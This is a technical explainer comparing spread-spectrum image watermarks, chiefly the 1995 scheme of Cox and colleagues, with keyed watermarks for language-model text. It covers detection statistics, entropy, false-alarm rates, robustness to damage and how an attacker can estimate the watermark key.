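# Spread-Spectrum Watermarks and Language-Model Text Watermarks: Do the Same Trade-offs Apply?

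## What a keyed watermark is and how it is detected

A digital watermark is information hidden in the material it describes. The name comes from papermaking. In the thirteenth century, Italian mills began sewing bent wire onto their paper moulds, which made the sheet thinner over the wire, so the maker's sign was visible when the paper was held to the light. Digital versions followed in the early 1990s, when owners of pictures, music and film wanted to trace copies across a growing internet. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes two decades of active research, a dip in the 2010s, and a revival after 2020 as generative models became popular.

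Spread-spectrum watermarking, a well-known design from the 1990s, adds a secret pattern across a whole image or recording that is too faint to notice at any single point. Text watermarks for language models, which took off in 2023, look similar. A secret key slightly influences many word choices, and the influence shows only when a program adds the choices up. European Union rules have required AI providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark in text from the company's new Claude models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that by 8 November the company also listed two older models as marked. Engineers in the 1990s had to trade faintness against durability and secrecy. Despite the similarity between the two methods, it isn't obvious that text watermarks face the same trade-offs.

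Every keyed watermark has a host, a key, an embedder and a detector. The host is the material that carries the mark, such as an image, a sound or a model's text. The key is a secret number that a pseudorandom generator turns into a pattern. The same key always produces the same pattern, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. The embedder works the pattern into the host, and the detector later uses the key to compute how closely a suspect copy agrees with the pattern. Before detection, people may crop photographs, compress songs or rewrite paragraphs. Fernandez treats this as a communication system in which the mark is the message and the host is the channel.

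Anthropic explains the principle with a board game. Instead of rolling dice, players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting from some digit deep in the sequence. The game plays the same as before, but someone with a record of the moves and a table of pi can check whether the two match. A long match is unlikely to be chance.

### Tokens, choice and entropy

A photograph exists before anyone marks it, but a language model produces its text and the mark together, so the mark has to be made through the choices that produce the text. Those choices are of tokens, the words and pieces of words in which a model writes. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*). At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, called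 the next-token distribution. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", the word "sugary" is very unlikely to come next, while "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. Ordinarily, a random number determines which word appears. Claude's watermark replaces that random number with one computed from the key and the preceding few words. Other schemes, such as the green-list scheme of 2023, raise the probabilities of tokens selected using the key.

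Entropy measures how much room such a choice leaves. For a distribution with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. If, to use invented figures, the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.4, "grey" 0.4 and "windy" 0.2, the entropy is about 1.5 bits. In another of Anthropic's sentences, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", if "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is 0.08 bits, which leaves almost no room for a watermark.

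Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that low entropy hurts a text watermark in two ways. A person and a machine will both continue "The quick brown fox" with the same words, so those words are no evidence of who wrote them. And a mark strong enough to force a different word would spoil the sentence. *TextSeal* (2026), a recent scheme for language models, gives a formula for how detection depends on entropy. Its detector gives unmarked text of T tokens an average score of T, and marked text an average score of at least T + 0.64H, where H is the entropy of the passage (in natural-logarithm units). When H is zero, the formula does not guarantee that marked text will score any higher than unmarked text. This is why Anthropic warns that code usually carries less of the mark than prose, and that a light proofread may carry too little to detect.

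### The test

Detection is a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the detector needs evidence to reject, is that the text has nothing to do with the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues formulate this as the text being produced without knowledge of their rule for favouring tokens, and *ClockMark* (2026), another text scheme, formulates it as the text being independent of the secret key. The null hypothesis is true of a Dickens novel and also of output from a rival company's model with a different key, so failing to find a mark does not show that a person wrote the text.

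Kirchenbauer and colleagues print a marked passage of 36 tokens that makes a good worked case. At each position their key picks out a quarter of the vocabulary, and the embedder makes those tokens likelier. Writing done without the key would land in the favoured quarter about one time in four, which is 9 tokens out of 36. The passage has 28. To judge the gap, divide it by the usual size of chance variation, the standard deviation:

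z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

G is the number of favoured tokens, T the number of tokens counted, and γ the share of the vocabulary that the key favours. The numerator is 19 and the denominator about 2.6, so z is about 7.3 (the paper prints 7.4). The number of favoured tokens is therefore more than seven standard deviations above what would be expected by chance.

The detector flags a text when z passes a threshold that its operator sets beforehand. The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked material that the detector wrongly flags. Under the bell curve, a threshold of 4 gives a rate of about 3 in 100,000. A text's p-value is the probability that unmarked material would score at least as high as that text. Fernandez distinguishes the p-value, which applies to a particular piece of content, from the false positive rate, which applies to the detector.

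A single token can't prove that a text is watermarked, because a quarter of tokens fall in the keyed part of the vocabulary by chance. Detection therefore relies on many tokens. Suppose instead that the keyed part is half the vocabulary, and a faint mark raises the share of tokens in it from 50% to 60%. Over T tokens, the surplus grows in proportion to T, while chance variation grows only with √T, so z averages 0.2√T. That is 2 after 100 tokens, 4 after 400 and 8 after 1,600. A mark half as strong requires four times as much text for the same confidence. *ByteMark* (2026) scores each position between 0 and 1 instead of counting hits, but its z also grows with the square root of length: z = √(12m) × (average score − ½), where m is the number of scored positions. Detecting spread-spectrum marks in images relies on the same arithmetic, with image points or frequencies in place of tokens.

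Real passages are often short, and people edit them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's watermark detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%, but 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Even the 80% figure depends on that 1% target, which is about 300 times the false positive rate at a threshold of z = 4.

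### How far to trust the false positive rate

A false-alarm rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, can be too high for screening many documents. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million documents, of which 1,000 are watermarked. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the unmarked ones raises 900 true alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are right. At a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, the false alarms would fall to about 30.

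The bell curve is misleading at very small false-alarm rates because it describes the count accurately only for very long texts. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) warns that theoretical and actual rates diverge below about one in a million. For the 36-token passage, the bell curve puts the probability of its score at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the exact binomial distribution gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is several hundred times larger. Both probabilities are small enough to flag this passage, but a detector that relied on the bell curve at such small probabilities would raise false alarms hundreds of times more often than its designer intended.

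Repeated text causes worse errors in detection. Text schemes commonly compute the pattern at each position from the tokens just before it, so a repeated phrase gets the same pattern each time, and the detector counts one chance match many times. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of 256 tokens of unmarked text about Nesothrips, a genus of insects, in which fragmentary Latin names keep recurring. The test returned a p-value of 10⁻²¹. A simple fix is to score each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once.

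Designers can also test the null hypothesis on real writing. The appendix to *TANGO* (2026), a mark for diffusion language models, scores 500 texts of random tokens and 500 natural ones. The random texts behave as theory predicts, with a mean z of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The natural texts have a lower mean z of −0.46 and a standard deviation of 1.08, because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated. None of the 500 natural texts passes z = 4, but a sample of this size can establish only that the false positive rate is below 0.74%, whereas theory predicts 0.003%.

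*ClockMark* treats the text as fixed and the key as random, which gives an exact false positive rate for texts of any length and style, as long as they are independent of the key. This guarantee is an average over keys. A company that uses one key for years has drawn only once, and that key could happen to favour phrases its customers use a lot.

No version of the test protects against forgery. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁴ all but rules out a chance match, but a forger who has learned enough of the key produces text that does depend on it.

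### Messages and originals

The watermarks in these examples are called zero-bit because the detector gives only a yes or a no. Multi-bit watermarks carry a message, such as an owner's name or the date on which a model produced a text. A multi-bit watermark can also give a yes or a no if the embedder writes a fixed message and the detector runs a binomial test on the number of bits it reads back correctly. With a 48-bit message, random guessing would get 40 or more bits right less than twice in a million tries. The bits share the available evidence, so a longer message leaves less evidence for each bit.

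Detection also depends on whether the detector has the unmarked original. An informed (or non-blind) detector does, so it can subtract the original from the suspect copy and search what remains for the watermark, as the image scheme of Cox and colleagues did in the 1990s. A blind detector has only the suspect copy, so the original's own irregularities act as noise, in addition to any damage. Informed detection is more accurate, but someone has to store every original and find the right one for each suspect copy.

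The distinction between detection with and without the unmarked original applies only partly to generated text, which has no such original to subtract. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count it as an advantage that their detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. The nearest equivalent to detection with the original is a method described by Liu and colleagues, which gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. Their detector has to estimate how much choice there was at each position, so it needs some language model and ideally the prompt.

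### Three demands and two questions

Designers want a watermark to be imperceptible and robust, and its key to stay secret. Imperceptibility is how little the mark changes the host. In an image, that change is a distortion of an existing picture, while in text it is a shift in the probabilities from which the model draws its words. Robustness is how well detection survives ordinary or deliberate alteration. Fernandez's examples for images are compression, cropping and resizing, and the usual threats to text are rewording and translation. Key secrecy is how hard it is to learn the secret pattern from marked material.

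Robustness and key secrecy are easy to confuse because an attacker can threaten both. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, argue that intent does not distinguish the two, since compressing an image is the same operation whether the aim is to save space or to remove the mark. They assign such ordinary processing to robustness and define security by what an opponent can learn. They assume the opponent knows the full algorithm and lacks only the key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the cryptographer who argued in 1883 that nobody can expect to keep a method secret for years. The principle matters because nobody can measure the protection that hiding a method gives. The security level is then the number of marked items the opponent must observe to estimate the key accurately enough.

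A watermark can be robust but insecure, or the reverse. If an archive adds the same strong secret pattern to every photograph, the pattern may survive any compression, yet someone who collects enough of the photographs may be able to work it out. An attacker who defeats a mark's robustness removes it from one copy, but an attacker who learns the key can remove or forge the mark on everything that depends on that key.

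Every watermarking scheme, old or new, raises the question of whether a stronger, more robust mark requires more change to the host. Fernandez reports that in practice it very often does, for media in general. Text may avoid this trade-off, because a key can determine choices that would otherwise be made at random.

Varying the key can make a watermark harder for an observer to reconstruct, but it also makes detection harder. The detector must work out which key was used for a given text, and each additional key it tries raises the chance of a false match. If it tries 1,000 unrelated keys, each with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, an unmarked text has about a 3% chance of matching at least one.

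## The spread-spectrum image watermark of Cox and colleagues

In October 1995, Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon described a watermark for pictures, sound and video in a technical report for NEC, the Japanese electronics company. The journal version is Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*. In *Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking*, Su and Girod (2002) credit the work with making spread-spectrum methods popular among watermark designers. NEC also patented the method, and the European patent, *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data*, published in 2006, contains the formulas.

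The term "spread spectrum" comes from radio, where a transmitter sends a narrow-band message over a much wider band. Each frequency carries very little of the message's energy, but a receiver that knows the spreading pattern can recombine the signal. Cox and colleagues treat the image as the wide band and the watermark as the message.

### Where the mark goes

Many earlier designers hid their marks where nobody would notice a change. L. F. Turner, for example, proposed replacing the least significant bits of randomly chosen audio samples with the bits of an identification code. Because changes to those bits are inaudible, anyone who knows the scheme can randomize them and destroy the code without making the recording sound worse. Ordinary processing can also destroy such marks. JPEG compression discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, along with any mark hidden in it.

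Cox and colleagues therefore put the mark in the parts of the picture that matter most to a viewer, where nobody can do much damage to the mark without also damaging the picture. In the US patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (2001, reproduced by Google Patents), they acknowledge that changes in these parts are also the easiest to see, so each change has to be very small and is easily lost in noise. They spread the mark over many places to solve this problem.

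To find the important parts, the embedder applies a frequency transform, such as the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole frame to fine grain. Each pattern has a coefficient that measures how much of it the picture contains. A 256 × 256 picture has 65,536 coefficients. The embedder leaves out the one for average brightness and takes the 1,000 or so largest of the rest, which in most pictures belong to the slow, low-frequency patterns. A coefficient's size only approximates how much its pattern matters to the eye. Cox and colleagues say that a designer could instead measure visibility by experiment, but in their own tests they ranked the coefficients by size.

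### Inserting it

The watermark W is a list of n random numbers, w₁ to wₙ, with n around 1,000. The embedder draws each from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then changes each chosen coefficient x into x′ by one of three formulas:

- additive: x′ = x + αw
- proportional: x′ = x(1 + αw)
- exponential: x′ = x·e^(αw)

The strength α sets how far the mark moves the coefficients. Finally, the embedder reverses the transform to produce an image that looks like the original.

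The additive formula works badly when coefficients differ greatly in size. In the inventors' example, adding 100 to a coefficient of 1,000,000 may be too little to establish a mark, while adding 100 to a coefficient of 10 distorts it unacceptably. The proportional formula avoids this by changing every coefficient by a similar percentage. The exponential formula gives almost the same result as the proportional one when αw is small, and for positive coefficients it adds αw to the logarithm of x.

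With α = 0.01 and every w between −1 and 1, the proportional formula changes no coefficient by more than 1%. But Cox and colleagues prefer to draw w from a normal distribution, and about a third of those draws fall outside that range. A list of 1,000 will usually include at least one above 3 or below −3, which changes its coefficient by more than 3%.

A single strength α may not suit every coefficient. Cox and colleagues suggest applying ordinary damage, such as compression, to a copy of the image, measuring how much each coefficient changes, and using a larger α for those that change more.

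All of these formulas need a host made of quantities that can change slightly. The patents cover sound, pictures and video, including pictures of pages of text, but exclude text in ASCII, the standard code that gives each character a number. The inventors don't explain the exclusion, but it is probably because raising the code for "a" by one turns it into "b", whereas raising a pixel's brightness by one unit is invisible.

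### Reading it back

The detector has the suspect picture, the original picture and W. It transforms both pictures, compares the chosen coefficients and solves the insertion formula for the watermark values. For the proportional formula this gives w* = (x*/x − 1)/α, where x* is the coefficient in the suspect picture. The resulting list W* would equal W if the watermarked picture were unchanged, but even rounding the pixel values for storage changes the coefficients a little.

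To measure how closely the two lists agree, the detector computes

sim(W, W*) = (W*·W) / √(W*·W*)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the suspect picture is unrelated to W, the products are as often negative as positive and tend to cancel. If it carries the mark, the products tend to be positive, so their sum is large.

Suppose that whoever made the suspect picture had no access to W. Then W* is a fixed list, and W is a set of independent normal draws. The sum W*·W is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance W*·W*, so dividing it by the square root of W*·W* gives a score that follows the standard normal distribution, whatever the picture. This result is exact because the mark itself consists of normal draws, whereas the normal distribution is only an approximation for the counts of favoured tokens in a text watermark.

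Cox and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5, which an unrelated picture exceeds about once in 3.5 million tests. They add that the threshold may need to be somewhat higher when the detector checks for many watermarks, for example because a seller marks each buyer's copy differently. With a million watermarks to check, an unrelated picture has about a 25% chance of scoring above 5 on at least one. A threshold of 6 reduces that chance to about 0.1%.

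The detector may also clean up W* before scoring it, because one badly damaged coefficient can greatly lower the score. If a single entry of W* is 100 where the rest are about 1, W*·W* rises from about 1,000 to about 11,000 and the score falls from about 32 to less than 11. The inventors try subtracting the average of W*, setting some of its entries to 0, or keeping only the sign of each entry. Keeping only the signs discards information and lowers the score of an undamaged picture from about 32 to about 25, but it stops any one coefficient from dominating. The false-alarm calculation still holds as long as the cleaning does not use W.

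### Faintness, length and noise

The score gives an exact version of the trade-off between hiding a mark and keeping it detectable. Suppose that damage adds an independent random error e to each entry, so that w* = w + e, and let s² be the variance of e. Then W*·W is about n, because each w² averages 1 and the errors cancel. W*·W* is about n(1 + s²), because the mark and the error both contribute. The expected score is therefore about

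n / √(n(1 + s²)) = √(n/(1 + s²))

For n = 1,000, the expected score is 31.6 with no noise and 10 when s² = 9. It falls to the threshold of 5 when s² = 39, where the noise has 39 times the power of the mark and the detector still finds the mark about half the time. Scores vary by about 1 around their expected value, so an operator who wants to catch about 98% of marked copies needs an expected score of 7, which limits s² to 19.

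| Length n | Score, no noise | Score, s² = 9 | Score, s² = 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Quadrupling the length doubles the score, just as quadrupling the number of tokens doubles z in a text watermark.

The strength α affects the score through s². With the additive formula, damage that shifts a coefficient by a typical amount σ shifts the extracted entry by σ/α, so s² = σ²/α². Doubling α cuts s² to a quarter, which raises a score of 5 at s² = 39 to about 9.6, but it also quadruples the total squared change to the picture. Without noise, the score is √n however faint the mark, because the detector can subtract the original.

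A longer mark can also be weaker and still be recovered. The patents state that the embedder can recover the mark when α is proportional to σ/√n, so four times as many coefficients allow a mark half as strong in each. To reach an expected score of 5, α has to be about 0.16σ with n = 1,000 and about 0.08σ with n = 4,000. The sum of the squared changes is about 25σ² in both cases, so spreading the mark over more coefficients makes each change smaller but leaves this total the same.

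Extending the mark into more coefficients adds less and less to the score, because a picture has only so many large coefficients and, under the proportional formula, noise of a given size does more harm to the mark in a small one. With α = 0.01, a typical entry of the mark is 100 in a coefficient of 10,000 and 1 in a coefficient of 100. Noise of typical size 100 is therefore as large as the mark in the first coefficient and a hundred times larger than the mark in the second.

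The same arithmetic gives the amount of random noise needed to erase the mark. For n = 1,000, an attacker has to reach s² = 39, which means adding noise about 6.2 times as large as the mark to every marked coefficient. If α is 0.1, the noise changes each of the thousand largest coefficients by about 62%, which would wreck the picture. If α is 0.01, the change is only about 6%, which a pirate might accept. Hartung and Kutter, in *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* (1999), conclude that a designer should ideally set the mark just below the threshold of perception. They add that this threshold is hard to find for real pictures and sounds, so designers usually have to test on volunteers. They also note that enlarging a picture or raising its contrast later may make a hidden mark visible.

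Cox and colleagues also rely on hiding where the mark is. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know which coefficients carry the mark has to add noise to all of them. This protection is weak if the attacker knows the method, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, because the mark changes each coefficient only slightly, so the largest coefficients of the marked picture are nearly the same ones as in the original. The secret in the basic version therefore lies almost entirely in the values of W. Cox and colleagues mention a variant that hides the locations better by picking the coefficients at random from a larger set of important ones.

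### What the picture survived

Cox and colleagues tested the method on one picture. They first compared the marked picture with 100 random watermarks, including the one they had embedded, and only that one produced a strong response. A hundred tries can't confirm a false-alarm rate of one in 3.5 million, so the evidence for that rate is the calculation.

They then damaged the picture in several ways. The patents describe the results in words and graphs, without listing scores.

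Cox and colleagues halved the picture's width and height, which discarded 75% of the data, and then enlarged it to its original size. The watermark's score was still well above chance. The mark also survived JPEG compression at 10% quality, which visibly distorted the picture, and at 5% quality. Koch, Rindfrey and Zhao had reported that an earlier mark, which they placed in middle frequencies, survived JPEG compression down to about 50% quality.

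In the cropping test, the inventors kept only the central quarter of the picture and filled in the rest from the unmarked original. The detector still responded above chance, and it responded more strongly after they subtracted the average and kept only the signs. Cropping probably does limited harm because a frequency pattern runs across the whole frame. A quarter of the picture therefore holds about a quarter of the mark's energy, and the filled-in part adds no noise, so by the formula the score should fall by about half, from 32 to 16. Hartung and Kutter call this kind of robustness "holographic" because a detector can usually recover the mark from a small fraction of the material.

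In the hardest test, Cox and colleagues printed the picture, photocopied the print, scanned the photocopy at 300 dots per inch and rescaled the result to 256 × 256 pixels, which added noticeable high-frequency noise. The score rose well above chance only after they subtracted the average and kept just the signs of the values.

These are impressive results for 1995, but they depended heavily on having the original picture. The inventors used it to determine what size to restore and to fill in the missing three quarters of the cropped picture, and the detector subtracted it to leave only the mark and the damage. The patents list rotation among the operations that a good watermark should survive, but they report no tests of it. To handle rotation, the inventors propose matching several points by hand between the original and the suspect copy and then undoing the change.

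### Several marks and several copies

Two further experiments put five marks into one picture. In one, Cox and colleagues marked a picture five times in succession, each time starting from the previous result. They then scored the final picture against 1,000 random watermarks, including the five they had used, and those five scored clearly higher than the rest. They suggest using repeated marking to record a document's history, with each copying step adding a mark.

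In the other experiment, they marked five copies separately and averaged them, as five buyers might do to try to remove the marks that identified them. All five marks were again clearly detectable.

For any one of the five marks, the other four act as noise with s² = 4, so with n = 1,000 its expected score is √(1,000/5), or about 14. The score is the same for averaging and successive marking because it doesn't depend on the overall size of W*. Successive marking changes the picture by five times the squared change of a single mark, while averaging reduces the squared change to a fifth of a single mark's. Buyers who average their copies therefore get a better picture than any of them bought, but it still identifies all five.

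The protection weakens as the group grows. With k copies, the expected score is √(1,000/k), which falls to 5 at 40 copies. The patents report no test with more than five copies, a small number for a film or photograph that thousands of people buy. The inventors say they chose normal draws partly because a mark made of only two values is much weaker against people who compare copies. With two values, any coefficient where two copies differ reveals both possible values, and the original lies halfway between them.

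### Is the strongest part of the picture the right place?

In the 1990s, designers disagreed about which image frequencies should carry a watermark. Some preferred middle frequencies as a compromise, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail but compression destroys it. Others argued for high frequencies. Cox and colleagues supported their own choice with reasoning and tests on one picture, and Su and Girod later supported it with a mathematical argument.

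Su and Girod consider an attacker who has only the marked picture and tries to estimate the mark and subtract it. The attacker uses a Wiener filter, a standard method for separating two mixed signals when their typical power at each frequency is known. At each frequency, the filter estimates the mark by multiplying the marked picture's signal by the mark's share of the total power. Suppose the mark has power 1 at every frequency, while the picture has power 10,000 at low frequencies and 1 at high ones. At low frequencies the estimate is about a ten-thousandth of the signal, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the mark. At high frequencies the estimate is half the signal, and subtracting it removes a good part of the mark.

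If the mark's power is a thousandth of the picture's at every frequency, the filter only scales the whole picture by a constant, and the attacker can't separate the mark from the picture. Su and Girod prove that a mark resists this attack best when its power is proportional to the picture's power at every frequency. They call this the power-spectrum condition.

They tested it on *Cameraman*, a standard 256 × 256 test photograph, with marks that had a thousandth of the picture's power. The attacker subtracted enough of the estimate to bring the detector's expected response to zero. The attack worked against a mark with equal power at all frequencies and against one in the middle frequencies, and the picture still looked good in both cases. When the mark satisfied the condition, the attack left an almost perfectly flat image, useless to a pirate.

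The result supports Cox and colleagues' choice of large coefficients and favours the proportional formula over the additive one. The proportional formula changes each coefficient x by αxw, so the mark's power follows the picture's within the chosen thousand coefficients. The additive formula gives the mark the same power in all of them. Neither formula fully satisfies the condition, because the method leaves the remaining coefficients unmarked.

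The proof assumes that the attacker can only apply the same filter across the whole picture and add noise, so it doesn't cover cropping, rotation or slight misalignment. It also assumes that the detector computes a fixed correlation and doesn't adapt to the attack. Su and Girod defend this assumption by arguing that a company can't easily change a detector once it has deployed it, while attackers can keep improving. They measure damage as mean squared error, which is only a rough guide to what people see, and they report that weighting the error by frequency made the problem intractable. Their analysis also assumes that the attacker has only one marked picture, rather than many that carry the same W.

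## How a spread-spectrum watermark leaks its key and loses alignment

When an archive marks photographs of different scenes with the same secret pattern, each photograph reveals a little of that pattern. Cayre and colleagues, who call the pattern the carrier, calculated how quickly this information accumulates.

### What leaks, and how fast

Cayre and colleagues treat the carriers as the key. Many people instead take the key to be the seed, the short secret number from which the embedder generates the carriers, but an attacker who has the carriers can reach the hidden channel without learning the seed. The attacker's copy of a carrier can be slightly wrong and still work, unlike a password. A 128-bit seed is too long to guess, but it gives no protection if an attacker can work out the carriers from the marked photographs.

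Their model of embedding is a sum:

y = x + (γ/√Nc) × (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …)

Here x is a list of Nv values from the host, such as frequency coefficients, and y is the same list after marking. There are Nc carriers, u₁, u₂ and so on, one for each bit of the hidden message, and each a is +1 or −1 depending on its bit. The strength γ sets the size of the whole mark, and dividing by √Nc keeps that size the same for any number of bits. If the host values have variance σx² and the entries of each carrier have a typical size of 1, the watermark-to-content ratio is γ²/σx². At a ratio of 0.01, the mark has a hundredth of the host's power, so it shifts each value by about a tenth of the values' typical size.

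Suppose there is one carrier and the attacker knows the message in every item, and therefore every sign. Each item then amounts to the carrier, scaled by γ, plus a host that acts as noise. Over N items the noise averages down, and the error variance in each estimated entry of the carrier is σx²/(Nγ²). Cayre and colleagues obtain this rate from Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity, which also sets a limit that no unbiased estimate can beat. With several carriers, each gets only a share of the power, and the security level, counted in marked items, becomes

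N* = Nc·σx²/γ²

With one carrier and a ratio of 0.01, N* is 100 items, the point at which the error in the estimate is as large as the carrier itself. The estimate improves gradually, with a correlation to the true carrier of 0.30 after 10 items, about 0.71 after 100, and 0.95 after 1,000. If the same total power carries a ten-bit message, N* rises to 1,000 items, because each carrier is weaker.

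An attacker may instead have marked items together with their unmarked originals. Someone who owns the original of a film has no reason to attack the marked copy, but can use the pair to learn the carriers and then attack other films. Cayre and colleagues give the example of old films that were first released without marks and later sold on marked DVDs. Subtracting the original from the marked copy removes the host, so making the mark faint does not protect it. With one carrier, a single pair reveals it except for its sign. With ten carriers, ten pairs with suitably different messages reveal the subspace of all weighted sums of the carriers. Identifying the individual carriers takes more pairs. One algorithm that Cayre and colleagues cite needs more than the square of the number of carriers, which here means more than 100 pairs.

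Most attackers have only marked copies and know neither the originals nor the messages. Cayre and colleagues expected this to make the carriers harder to estimate, and were surprised to find the same security level as with known messages. For several carriers, this result is an approximation based on the one-carrier case, because the exact calculation fails. The attacker still learns less, because the order and signs of the carriers remain unknown. The attacker can therefore erase a message but can't read it or write a chosen one, though a few known messages would reveal the order and signs. In the journal version, *Watermarking security*, simulated attackers recovered the carriers using algorithms for separating mixed signals.

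Not every watermark leaks this way. Cayre and colleagues also analyse a scheme that overwrites bits of the host at secret positions, much as Turner proposed for audio. If the host bits and the messages are both random, an attacker who has only marked copies learns nothing about the positions, however many copies they collect. But an attacker who also knows the messages can find the positions, and about 9 items are enough when there are 512 possible positions. The positions also leak when every item carries the same message, because the marked bits are the ones that never change.

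A detector can leak the key as well. Some products, such as film players with copy protection, give every customer a detector, and an attacker can learn the carrier by watching how it responds to altered copies. Cayre and colleagues estimate that this takes around Nv tries for ordinary spread spectrum, where Nv is the number of values the mark is spread over, so a mark spread over 10,000 values would take about 10,000 tries. For certain schemes that use different keys for embedding and detection, the number rises to about Nv², or 100 million.

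### Fainter marks leak more slowly

The ratio γ²/σx² also determines how well a blind detector works, because the host is noise to both the detector and the attacker. For one carrier, the expected score on an undamaged item is about √(Nv·γ²/σx²). Changing the strength therefore changes both numbers, as in this example with 10,000 host values.

| Watermark-to-content ratio | Expected detection score | Security level N* |
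|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 | 25 items |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 items |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 400 items |

Halving the mark's amplitude makes it harder to notice and quadruples the number of marked items an attacker needs to estimate the key. But it also halves the detection score, which makes the mark less robust to compression and cropping.

Spreading the mark over more values eases the conflict. A mark at a ratio of 0.0025 over 40,000 values has the same score of 10 as a mark at 0.01 over 10,000 values, but its security level is 400 items instead of 100. The extra values must use new carrier entries. Repeating one short carrier in every scene of a film gives both the detector and the attacker more evidence, because the attacker can treat each scene as a separate item.

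The owner could also use a new carrier for every item, so that information about any one carrier doesn't accumulate across items, but a blind detector would then have to search for the right carrier.

### Hiding the carrier in the host's own variation

Cayre and colleagues cite a theorem by Comon that mixed signals can be separated only if at most one of the hidden signals follows a bell curve. Ordinary spread spectrum meets this condition because its message signs take just two values, so an attacker can easily separate them. *Natural Watermarking* presents a method that prevents this by giving the host's correlations with the secret carriers exactly the distribution they would have without a mark, a bell curve centred on zero.

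It does so by writing each bit in the sign of the host's existing correlation with the carrier. If the correlation already has the sign that encodes the bit, the embedder changes nothing. Otherwise, it reverses the correlation and keeps its size. Positive and negative correlations are equally common in unmarked hosts, so marking a collection with random messages leaves its statistics unchanged. An attacker who has only marked copies cannot estimate the carriers, however many copies there are.

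In exchange, the designer gives up control of the strength, because the size of each correlation depends on the host. Many correlations are close to zero, so a little damage reverses their sign. If processing adds Gaussian noise a tenth as large as a typical correlation, about 3% of the bits are wrong, and if the noise is as large as a typical correlation, 25% are. A robust extension of the method enlarges the correlations, but the marked items then vary more along the secret directions than along others, which an attacker can use to find the subspace that contains the carriers.

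*Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes for WOA data-hiding* sorts methods by how much an attacker can learn in a watermarked-only attack (WOA), where the attacker has only marked copies. In the lowest class, insecurity, the attacker can estimate the carriers. Under key-security, the attacker can find the subspace that contains the carriers but not the carriers themselves. Under subspace-security, the attacker cannot find the subspace either. In the highest class, stego-security, marked items are statistically the same as unmarked ones. Natural Watermarking can reach subspace-security or stego-security. Circular Watermarking reaches only key-security, but it is about as robust as ordinary, insecure spread spectrum.

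Mathon, Cayre and Bas compared both methods with two insecure ones on 2,000 holiday photographs. They concluded that key-security is the highest security class achievable in practice for images. So image watermarks can have a good deal of secrecy with little loss of robustness, but an attacker who has found the subspace can still concentrate the damage there.

All these guarantees assume that the messages vary and are unknown. A yes-or-no mark that always pushes the correlation in the same direction would reveal Natural Watermarking's carrier, because the marked items would be shifted towards the carrier on average.

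### Effective key length

Counting marked items doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who has none and guesses the key. *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) proposes a measure closer to cryptographic key length. Under this measure, two keys are equivalent if one detects nearly all the items marked with the other (at least 95% in the paper's calculations). If a random guess is equivalent to the true key with probability P, the effective key length is −log₂P bits. In one simple scheme, half of all random keys decode the mark, so the effective length is 1 bit however long the seed is.

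Bas and Furon's detectors measure the angle between the item and the key in a space with Nv dimensions, and they detect anything inside a narrow double cone around the key. If the embedder pushes items deep into the cone, a key that points in a somewhat different direction still detects them all, so many guesses succeed. But if the items lie just inside the surface, even a small error in the key misses some of them. Fainter marks leave items nearer the surface, so they give longer keys. With 128 dimensions and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the key length passes 100 bits once the host has more than about four times the mark's power. For one of the two embedders they tested, the length falls towards 13 bits as the mark becomes overwhelmingly strong.

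The two embedders push items into the cone along different paths. The first, which theory shows to be the most robust against random noise, also had the longer key at every strength where the two differed. Bas and Furon conclude that security "is not antagonist with robustness". Their evidence supports this for a choice between embedding methods at equal distortion, but within either method, a stronger mark still means a shorter key. The second embedder was also designed for worst-case attacks rather than random noise.

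*Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems*, which studies marks that carry messages, also finds a trade-off between robustness and security, but *A New Measure of Watermarking Security* reports settings in which an improved form of spread spectrum beats the ordinary form on both. The improved form may waste less of its strength. If so, a designer who switches to it gains both robustness and security but still has to trade one against the other.

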